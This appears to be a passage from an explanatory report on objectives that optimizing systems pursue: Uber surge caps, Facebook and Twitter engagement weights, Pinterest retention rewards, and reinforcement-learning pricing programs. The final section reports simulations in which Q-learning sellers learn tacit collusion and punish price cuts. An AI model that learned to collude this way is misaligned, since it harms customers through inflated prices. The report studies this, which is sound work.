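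Uber adopted a similar formula across the United States and promised to give the American Red Cross its 20% commission on fares from emergency surge trips, according to its announcement, *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters*. Drivers could still earn more in an emergency, but Uber no longer profited directly from a higher multiplier.

In a blizzard in January 2015, the formula capped fares at 2.8 times normal in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, while Uber's rival Lyft chose a limit of 2 times, Fortune (2015) reported. During a snowstorm the following January, UberX's cap in New York was 3.5 times normal, according to Hahn's *Uber reaches deal with NY attorney general to cap surge pricing*. A week before that storm, New York's city council had dropped a proposal for a general limit on surge pricing. A few weeks of high prices will raise a cap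 based on Uber's own recent prices, and the price bands on US stocks have the same weakness.

### The Sydney siege

New York's rule depended on the governor declaring a state of emergency. That works for a storm, which forecasters can predict, but an attack may be over before anyone signs a declaration. On December 15, 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people hurried to leave the area, Uber's software, which detected the shortage of cars but not its cause, raised fares to about four times normal.

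Uber at first defended the higher fares as a way to bring in drivers. After an outcry, it made rides out of the city center free, refunded earlier passengers and continued to pay drivers extra. Uber avoided the usual conflict between affordable fares and a supply of cars by paying the difference itself. A company could hardly afford to do this for a year across a whole state.

In 2018, Uber announced that its security staff would cap fares in a crisis and refund riders who were overcharged before staff recognized it, according to Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018). Staff at four regional security centers assess an event and "may immediately cap" prices nearby. Like a kill switch on a trading program, the cap works only once someone recognizes the problem. Refunds help riders who have already overpaid, but not people who stayed because they couldn't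 afford the fare.

### Do caps cause shortages?

Economists often object that a price cap creates a shortage. In the concert example, a cap of 1.25 leaves 50 people without a ride and reduces completed rides from 250 to 225. The cars go to the people who ask first, who may not be the ones who need them most.

In the same example, a cap could help if Uber maximized fares and charged twice the normal price. Capping the price at 1.5 times normal would then raise the number of rides from 200 to 250. Using a more general model, Bibler and Tremblay (2026) also find in *Price Caps on Platforms using Dynamic Pricing* that a cap can make people better off overall, but does harm if it lowers both the price and the number of rides.

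Nevada unintentionally tested a very strict cap. Its rules forbid ride-hailing companies from charging more than their base fare during a state of emergency, and the COVID-19 emergency lasted more than a year from March 2020. By April 2021, Uber was completing only half of the rides requested in Las Vegas, and peak waiting times were up 225%, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Sisolak rolls back restrictions on Uber pricing*. Governor Steve Sisolak lifted the ban that year.

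Bibler and Tremblay compared ride receipts from Nevada with receipts from other states before and after the price cap was lifted. Relative to the other states, prices in Nevada rose by 11% to 17% and the number of rides by 13% to 16%. Since people took more rides at higher prices, the cap had probably been limiting supply. The researchers estimate that lifting it raised total welfare in this market by 12% to 19%. In their model, limiting the companies' commission to 15% would have raised welfare by 31% relative to the price cap.

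The pandemic makes these estimates less certain. Conditions were changing quickly as the state reopened, and KNPR's *Uber, Lyft Driver Shortages Make Getting Around Town Harder* (2021) reported that unemployment benefits may also have kept drivers at home. *Price Caps on Platforms using Dynamic Pricing* (Carballa-Smichowski, 2026), a conference discussion of the study, praised its basic comparison but suggested better controls for COVID-19 restrictions. Carballa-Smichowski also asked why the effects were statistically significant in logarithms but not in levels, and pointed out that the model leaves out waiting times. The direction of the result is more credible than the exact welfare gain.

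A cap at the base fare is also far stricter than New York's, so Nevada's experience is weak evidence against caps in general. While the ban was in force, Uber drafted an alternative that would have capped emergency multipliers at the average of the three highest from the previous 60 days, according to The Nevada Independent. If the highest daily multipliers were 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.8, Uber's formula would set the cap at 3.5, while New York's would set it at 2.8 because it excludes the three highest.

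Defenders of caps reply that an emergency market has problems besides shortages. How much people will pay depends on their wealth, so a rich person who is late for dinner can outbid a poor person who needs to reach a hospital. Many people also object to the price increase itself. In a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm.

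Economists can answer that waiting in line is also unfair, since it favors people who are lucky or have time. The strength of that answer depends largely on how quickly supply can grow. Over a year in Las Vegas, higher pay could bring back drivers who had quit, so riders lost many trips under a cap. In the first hour of a siege, few extra drivers can arrive, and a high fare mostly determines who gets the cars already there. A cap is therefore easiest to justify in sudden, short emergencies, provided it expires soon afterwards.

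### Surge limits in 2026

Nevada kept its strict rule for emergencies. In August, the Nevada Transportation Authority reminded rideshare companies that they could not charge more than the base fare in areas covered by a wildfire emergency (*Rideshare Surge Pricing Prohibited During Governor's Declared State of Emergency*, 2026). A New York bill would also ban surge pricing in declared emergencies, replacing a moving cap, with a penalty of $250 for each violation, according to BillTrack50.

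Some governments have capped surge prices outside emergencies, or proposed to. During the Christmas season of 2025, the Philippines barred the surge part of a fare from exceeding the combined charges for distance and time, according to Xpress' *Important Notice on Temporary Surge Pricing Cap*. The Indian state of Maharashtra proposed a permanent limit of 1.5 times the base fare and a limit on discounts, according to Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Govt Issues Draft Rules to Regulate Ride-Hailing Platforms*. A fixed limit is easier to check than New York's formula and does not rise with a company's past prices, but it is more likely to cause shortages on the busiest nights.

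Newer disputes often concern the data used to set a fare as well as its size. In 2016 Uber began replacing the visible multiplier with a single upfront price, which makes it harder for riders to tell whether a surge limit applies. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber and Lyft quoted different customers very different prices for the same trip. A bill before the Washington, D.C., council would ban fare discrimination based on surveillance and require more insurance (Dil, *As D.C. weighs rideshare reform, Uber warns of higher fares*, 2026). Uber predicted in October that the bill would raise fares by 10% in its first year, partly through higher insurance costs and partly because fewer drivers would mean more surge pricing.

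## Engagement weights at Facebook and Twitter, 2018 to 2026

YouTube's ranker mostly maximized watch time, but a social network's ranker combines likes, comments, shares and other responses, so the company must decide how much weight to give each. In 2018, Facebook chose weights that favored posts people argued about, and its staff spent the next three years trying to correct the effects. Researchers have since run large experiments on Facebook and on Twitter, which became X in 2023. Ranking by engagement clearly keeps people on a site longer, and on Twitter it favored hostile political posts, but its effect on people's political views is harder to detect.

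### Thirty points for a comment

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less, and the company never fully worked out why. In January 2018, the head of its News Feed announced that Facebook would give priority to posts that start conversations (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice, since he expected people to spend less time on the site but to get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that staff also wanted to stop the decline in comments and original posts. The article drew on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager.

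Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the points it used in the first half of 2018.

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare (roughly, five or more different words) | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the two people were. It halved the points for people who merely belonged to the same group and multiplied them by 0.3 for strangers. The feed favored posts with the most expected points.

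The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments to predict how much more people would post in response. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which may differ from what they found meaningful. For example, many people in the survey placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a sentence of text received the same weight as a comment.

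The next table scores two invented posts, assuming that everyone who responds is a friend and that friends' responses count in full.

| Response | Points each | Holiday photo | Points | Political argument | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 20 "love" | 100 | 40 "angry" | 200 |
| Long comments | 30 | 4 | 120 | 30 | 900 |
| Reshares with text | 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 150 |
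| Total | | 224 | 420 | 105 | 1,280 |

The argument draws fewer than half as many responses as the photo but scores three times as much. Most of its points come from comments, and a comment earned 30 points whether it praised the author or insulted them. The adjustment for closeness offered some protection, because if the people arguing were all strangers, the post would score only 384 and rank just below the photo.

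Twitter used a similar scale. In the ranking code it published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted reply that the author then engaged with counted 150 times as much. Twitter also subtracted points for bad outcomes, and a predicted report canceled out 738 predicted likes. An angry reply still counted in the post's favor unless someone reported the post.

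### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, according to Hagey and Horwitz, while time on the platform declined as predicted. According to a November 2019 staff note described by Metz, the metric raised revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. Time on the platform could have fallen while News Feed time rose if people watched fewer videos elsewhere on Facebook. But in India, relying on the metric reduced the number of daily Android users, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that maximizing MSI no longer increased visits.

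Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had become worse. That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a post about things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or quarreling about race. Facebook's researchers then found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains.

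Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the party's posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. In other work, they found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

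The parties had an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own tactics, and Peretti's business depended on traffic from the site. Some of the outside evidence is also weak. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, before the new ranking. The comment study is more convincing because it relied on behavior rather than complaints, although it can't show whether angry comments caused the clicks or whether provocative articles attracted both. The internal research is good evidence that the weights rewarded hostility, but much weaker evidence of how far they changed what users believed.

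Facebook mostly answered the accusation that it had divided the United States by itself. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, argued that American polarization began decades before social media and had fallen in several countries where many people use it. The company said that research on well-being had motivated the 2018 change, and that hate speech made up only about 0.05% of what people saw. These points count against the accusation, but they don't address whether Facebook's formula gave publishers and parties a reason to be nastier. The memo also concedes that people became more likely to see the posts of a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

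### Correcting the formula

Facebook's ranker also gave a post credit for the comments and shares it was likely to collect as it passed from one person to the next. A post could therefore rise in your feed because your friends' friends were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, lowering this credit for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

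Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it significantly reduced engagement (a "material tradeoff with MSI impact").

Limiting the change to two subjects also made it depend on classifiers that could recognize them. In many countries at risk of violence, the civic classifier missed a lot of civic content. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* therefore described a one-month test of limits that applied regardless of a post's subject. One slowed posts that were spreading quickly, another demoted posts that had already been through two or more reshares, and a third removed the credit for predicted reshares from all posts. Facebook had already demoted long reshare chains in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where staff found that doing so reduced inflammatory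 content.

Facebook took longer to fix the weight of the angry reaction. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces that weight through the leaked documents. Facebook cut all emoji reactions from five points to four in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news, but managers rejected a plan to give different emotions different weights. In 2020, Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. All five new emojis had started with the same weight. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* made this point in objecting to the Washington Post's headline, which suggested that Facebook had singled out anger for a bonus.

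Facebook put off cutting the weight to zero for more than a year. After the cut, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and their level of activity did not change. Other changes Facebook made at about the same time, such as no longer counting one-character comments, may explain part of the improvement.

The effect is surprising given the sample posts alone. With the new reaction weights and comments unchanged at 30 points, the political argument still outscores the photo, 1,080 to 360. A plausible explanation is that the worst posts drew far more angry reactions than an ordinary political quarrel does.

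### Scores without a ceiling

Facebook's demotions had the least effect on the most viral posts. A demotion typically cut a post's score by half, which was normally enough to push it well down the feed, since the average post scored a few hundred. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, according to Merrill and Oremus. Those posts stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. Bringing one down to the average would have taken about 22 halvings.

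Facebook weighted live video at up to 600 times the normal value because it wanted people to adopt the feature. Staff found that this had helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

That cap was one of the emergency measures that Facebook called "break the glass." The company had prepared 63 of them for the 2020 election. One reduced a post's score in proportion to the estimated chance that it broke the rules on hate speech or incitement, so a 5% chance meant a 5% cut. Others froze commenting in groups with many hateful or violent comments, or slowed the spread of links from unfamiliar websites. Staff knew that many of these measures would reduce growth.

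Facebook began withdrawing the measures about a month after the vote and brought several back on the day of the riot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported up to 22 withdrawals, based on an internal spreadsheet, while congressional investigators later counted at least 34. Facebook made a few measures permanent, including the removal of civic groups from recommendations.

Haugen said that Facebook had withdrawn the measures to put growth ahead of safety. CNN (2021) reported that documents she supplied indicate the company had dropped some other changes that reduced misinformation because those changes slowed growth. Facebook replied that the measures were blunt and had also suppressed a great deal of harmless content, and that it withdrew them when its data showed a return to normal. Former congressional investigators writing in Just Security partly supported the company. They found little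 direct evidence of a financial motive in the case of the 2020 election, and said that staff who wanted bold action more often met political objections. Facebook's managers had worried for years about angering Republicans. The open-ended goal therefore explains the 2018 weights better than it explains the December 2020 decisions.

In August 2021, after users asked for less politics in surveys, Facebook said it would expand tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. The change was close to what Stepanov's team had proposed 16 months earlier. Lars Backstrom, the engineer in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the drawbacks of relying on engagement for subjects like politics outweighed the benefits. In January 2025 the company, now called Meta, said it would show more political content to people who wanted it.

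### Why more use can mean less benefit

A company that wanted only to make its users happy, and had no interest in advertising revenue, might still harm them by maximizing engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a simple model. It compares the company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

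The model divides each user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. An item in the feed is worth v on average to the reflective self, and viewing it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability q. On average it wants 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each.

The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. With probability p, that item makes the user go on to the next one without thinking. Once the reflective self has had enough, any further items are worth nothing to it and cost W each. The expected number of these unwanted items is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). Session length T and net benefit S are therefore

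T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

A higher p raises T and lowers S. The table uses v = 1.3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items.

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The company sees sessions lengthen steadily as it makes its content harder to put down. Engagement peaks at exactly the point where the user gains nothing from the visit. Beyond that point, the user's reflective self stops opening the app, which matches the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes an account.

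The company can't detect the problem from session length, because better content also makes sessions longer. If p stays at zero and the feed becomes interesting enough that people want 13 items, T is also 13, but the benefit is 3.9.

More tempting content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose v = 1.3 + 0.4p. The net benefit then rises from 3 to a peak of 4 at p = 0.5, where the user views 11 items. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.87, where the user views 16.5 items and the net benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement is a good proxy for benefit up to the peak, so a company that tested only small changes would have good reason to trust it.

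The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's real ones, which not everyone would accept in a case like an evening spent watching silly videos. It also assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will go. If they are too optimistic, they will keep coming back to an app that makes them worse off. Even if they predict perfectly, their return shows only that they expect a benefit above zero. A company that maximizes return visits therefore has a reason to stop before people quit, but no strong reason to go back to the point where they benefit most.

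*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who sometimes refuse tempting content to change what the feed shows them later. If someone would watch a tempting video for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four, they must refuse the tempting kind more than 60% of the time before the rewarding kind produces more engagement. Each refusal gives up some immediate enjoyment, so only people who plan far enough ahead find it worthwhile. Adding a button for signaling disinterest greatly reduces how far ahead users need to plan, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. However, many YouTube users don't know about its "Not interested" button.

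Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, extends the argument to society. She proposes that rankers learn people's impulsive reactions before their considered judgments because impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and easier to predict. The ranker then shows more of what provokes those reactions and learns from the new ones. Lerman attributes political polarization, among other harms, to this loop. The experimental evidence that engagement ranking favors provocative posts is stronger than the evidence that it polarizes people.

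### What Twitter's ranking raised and lowered

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in a journal in 2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranker chose for about 800 users with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. The same users rated both sets, so differences between users could not explain the results.

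Among political posts, 62% of those the ranker selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46% and 38%, respectively. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the political posts the ranker selected. They slightly preferred the ranker's selections overall, but not its political ones, so engagement was a poor proxy for which political posts people wanted.

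The audit also compared how often accounts appeared among the first ten posts in the ranked and chronological feeds. News organizations appeared much less often in the ranked feeds, with Reuters down 518 appearances and The New York Times down 394. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared 1,236 more times, while the account with the next largest gain appeared 144 more times. Engagement weights alone are unlikely to explain that gap. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that month that Twitter's engineers had changed the code to promote Musk's posts, so some of the ranker's effects may have been Musk's choice.

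### Switching the ranking off, and on

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023), academics working with Meta researchers, tested whether removing engagement ranking would reduce polarization. For three months, they gave a chronological feed to a random share of more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users, and they ran a parallel trial on Instagram.

People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those who kept the usual ranking. The chronological group spent 37% more time there than the average American user, and the ranked group spent 73% more. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee wrote that use drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off.

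The new feed contained about half as much uncivil content, but more politics and over two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources. After three months, polarization, political knowledge and attitudes had not changed significantly. In a companion trial, the researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of a similar number of people, who then saw less political news and learned less of it. Their views didn't measurably change either.

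This is strong evidence that switching to a chronological feed for a few months does little to reduce polarization, but weaker evidence that the ranking had been harmless. The trial ran from late September to late December 2020, so it overlapped with the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook's ranked feed carried less misinformation than usual for part of that time, which would make it look better in the comparison. Three months is also short compared with the years people had already spent using the ranked feed.

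A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of posts expressing hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules. Their browser extension used a language model to find these posts, then moved them up or down in people's feeds on X, without needing X's cooperation. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers used the extension for ten days.

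People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Two points is small, but the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the American public. The effect is less likely to be a fluke because it appeared in both directions and did not differ detectably between parties. It is unknown whether it would last or grow over months. One advantage of reducing hostile posts as a remedy is that it leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

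The field experiment on X that Gauthier and colleagues published in 2026 may help explain why the Facebook trial found nothing. In 2023, they assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to either the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Some users had previously used the other feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

Switching the ranked feed on increased engagement and moved people's opinions in a conservative direction on issues such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A trial that only removes ranking can therefore miss effects that persist without it.

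Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party or which party they identified with, which matches the Facebook study's result. The X study also found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media, consistent with the audit's list of accounts. But because the experiment compares X's whole ranking with no ranking, it can't separate the effects of pursuing engagement from those of X's other choices.

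### Signals other than engagement

Platforms can also rank posts using information other than clicks and comments. They can ask people whether a post was worth their time, have trained evaluators rate its quality, or look for posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Facebook used a rating of news publishers' quality to rank posts after the 2020 election and dropped it about a month later.

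Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence on such signals after a workshop with industry and academic experts. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Adding quality ratings and survey answers can increase retention further. Ranking changes can reduce how often people report bad experiences such as harassment, but their effects on well-being or polarization are rarely large enough for an ordinary test to detect.

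The finding on retention is good news for users whose interests match the platform's, because a company has a commercial reason to adopt any signal that brings people back. That reason doesn't extend to signals that reduce harm at the expense of retention, and Zuckerberg's condition for Stepanov's proposal suggests that a company may reject them.

When Milli and colleagues reordered the Twitter posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feeds contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer posts from the other political side, because people tend not to ask for those. Like YouTube's satisfaction surveys, these ratings also don't measure harm to anyone other than the person answering.

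### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest, where people collect pictures for projects such as recipes and home decoration, still optimizes for engagement, but no longer only for immediate clicks. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) state in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that the aim is retention. Return visits are too rare and too delayed to train a ranker on directly, so the team looked for behavior within a session that predicts them.

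Researchers studied people who used Pinterest at most one day a week and asked which of them would soon become active on three or more days a week. About 4% did. The best predictors were saving pictures and exploring related ones in depth. People who skimmed many subjects were less likely to become that active, once the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen. Without that adjustment, they had appeared more likely to.

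The company built three "downstream rewards" from this. The first credits a recommendation for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit for later steps. If each action is worth one point and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a recommendation followed by a save on the second step and a download on the third earns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 points. The second favors pictures that draw people into a new interest. The third penalizes pictures that people open and abandon almost at once, which is a reasonable defense against clickbait.

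An early version of the penalty treated any view of under a second as a failure. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period occasional users became less engaged and returned less. The team found that half a second was a better threshold for them. With separate thresholds for occasional users and everyone else, the trend turned positive for both groups.

In live tests lasting about a month, each of the three rewards increased total time spent.

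| Addition to the home feed's ranking | Sessions with a meaningful action | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Credit for later saves | +0.16% | Not reported |
| Penalty for abandoned pictures | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Reward for new interests | +0.1% | +0.15% |

The penalty increased time spent the most, although it is the part that looks most like a limit. People also hid and reported fewer pictures, which is some evidence that they liked what they saw. But Wang and colleagues count longer sessions as success mainly because people return sooner after them, a link they acknowledge is only a correlation. People may return sooner because they found something useful, such as a good recipe, or because they have a habit they would like to break.

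Pinterest's engineers also protect the original goal by choosing weights that improve retention while leaving immediate engagement unchanged. Facebook similarly accepted safety changes that did not reduce its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric. A secondary objective can restrain a ranker only if it sometimes outweighs the main one, and both of Pinterest's objectives reward further use. The new system optimizes over a longer period than a ranker that counts clicks, but it does not define how much use is enough.

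## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, 2020 to 2026

The programs that drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly* followed fixed rules, but newer pricing software can develop its own by trying different prices and recording what each one earns. In simulations published since 2020, programs told only to maximize their own seller's profit have often learned to keep prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. Data from German gas stations suggest that this also happens in real markets, though the cause there is harder to establish.

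### The repeated pricing game

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products. In each round both set a price at the same moment and customers choose. Each seller then sees both prices and its own profit, and the next round begins. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first seller is

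q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs the seller $1. With 100 customers a round, the formula gives these results:

| Prices | Units sold | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.473 | 47 each | $22.3 each |
| Both charge $1.925 | 36 each | $33.7 each |
| One charges $1.66, the other $1.925 | 62 and 22 | $41.2 and $20.0 |

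The first row is the competitive benchmark. When one seller charges $1.473, the other earns the most in that round by charging the same. The second row is the monopoly benchmark, the price a single owner of both products would choose. The third row shows why two separate sellers would struggle to maintain the monopoly price. Either can raise its profit from $33.7 to $41.2 by cutting its price to $1.66, mostly at the other's expense.

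A seller that expects to meet the same rival again also has to consider how the rival will respond. Suppose a price cut makes both sellers return to the competitive price for good. The seller that cut its price gains $7.5 once and loses $11.4 in every later round. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now, the later losses add up to 11.4 × δ/(1 − δ). This exceeds 7.5 when δ is above about 0.4, so a seller with a δ above that level earns more by keeping its price high.

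To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues used a measure called the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profit gain is zero at the competitive benchmark and 100% at the monopoly benchmark. Two sellers that each earn $32 a round in this market have a profit gain of 9.7/11.4, or 85%.

### What the programs learned

Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table in which Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total future profit from charging price a when the last round's two prices were s. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations of last-round prices and 15 entries for each, or 3,375 in all. At first the program picks prices at random to try all of them. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it still picked at random in two-thirds of rounds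 after 100,000 rounds, but in only about 2% after a million.

After every round, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new state)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and in this setting it was 0.15, with δ at 0.95. Suppose both sellers have been charging the monopoly price and the program's estimate for cutting to $1.66 is 680. It makes the cut and earns 41.2. The rival then lowers its own price, and the best estimate for the new situation is only 650. The updated estimate is

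0.85 × 680 + 0.15 × (41.2 + 0.95 × 650) ≈ 676.8

The program's estimate of the value of cutting its price falls even though the round was unusually profitable. After two more such rounds, the estimate drops to about 672, below the 674 value of a steady monopoly profit (33.7/0.05). The program then stops cutting its price.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs at each of many combinations of learning rate and experimentation. They treated a pair as finished when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. With both settings in the middle of their ranges, this took about 850,000 rounds on average. The profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the combinations and 85% in the setting described above. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Prices almost always ended above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level.

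Economists call high prices collusion only if a seller that cuts its price suffers for it later. Otherwise, prices may be high because sellers have failed to notice that a cut would be profitable. To test for collusion, the researchers took control of one program after learning had finished and forced it to cut its price for a single round. In pairs that had settled at $1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly $1.54. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they returned to their original prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the long-run profits of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

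After a slight forced price cut, both programs went even lower in the next round before returning to higher prices. A simple drift back to the usual price would not produce this further drop, but it is consistent with a punishment that both programs had learned to account for.

The programs learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. If one program will respond to a price cut by lowering its own price, the other earns the most by keeping its price high. In about half of the pairs, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other's stayed the same, and the rest came close.

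The open-ended goal was only part of the cause, because programs with the same goal set roughly competitive prices under other conditions. Profit gains were small when the programs could not remember past prices. When the programs put little weight on the future (δ = 0.35), the gain was 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. Capping the profit that counted toward the goal would not necessarily have prevented the high prices. A seller that counted only its first $22 of profit per round would have no reason either to keep prices high or to lower them, because it would earn at least $22 at both benchmarks in the table.

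### Objections to the simulations

At one round every five minutes, 850,000 rounds take about eight years. Sellers could train their programs in a simulated market first, but this helps only partly. When Calvano and colleagues put trained programs into new pairs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so the programs had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The new pairs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The original pairs were also earning more than competitive profits long before they finished learning. Slow learning is still a serious objection to applying these results to shops that change prices a few times a day. It matters less in financial markets, where programs can interact millions of times in a few days and later simulations have found similar behavior.

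The result also depends on the market's design. When one seller entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and price cuts were often profitable. Both programs in a pair used the same learning method, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that programs using different methods might coordinate less easily.

Other critics suspect that apparent collusion may be the programs' mistake. Suppose both sellers in the table happen to raise their prices from $1.473 to $1.925 at the same time. Each seller's sales fall from 47 to 36, but if only one had raised its price, its sales would have fallen to 13. A program that ignores its rival's price will therefore underestimate how many sales it loses by charging more, and will keep its price too high by accident. In a 2008 simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, Q-learning programs restricted output more without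 memory than with it, although they could not have punished a rival without memory.

Calvano and colleagues have convincing evidence that the programs in their own experiment colluded rather than misjudged demand. Programs without memory priced almost competitively, and profit gains were highest in the settings where punishments were harshest. This evidence does not extend to every other pricing program. Customers pay too much in either case, but collusion is likely to last longer, because a seller has good reason to replace software that misjudges demand and no commercial reason to replace software that colludes profitably.

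Prices can also rise without mistakes or learned punishment. The economists Brown and MacKay model firms that reprice at different speeds and choose a pricing rule instead of a price. A slow firm knows that a fast rival will respond to a price cut before the cut wins many customers, so the slow firm has less reason to cut. In their model, both speed differences and rules that react to rivals can raise prices above the usual competitive level.

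### German gas stations

German gas stations changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and about 18 times a day by early 2024, according to the country's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025). The stations' prices are public, which lets drivers compare them but also lets software monitor every rival. Programs that learn from this data became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined the margins of stations that adopted these programs.

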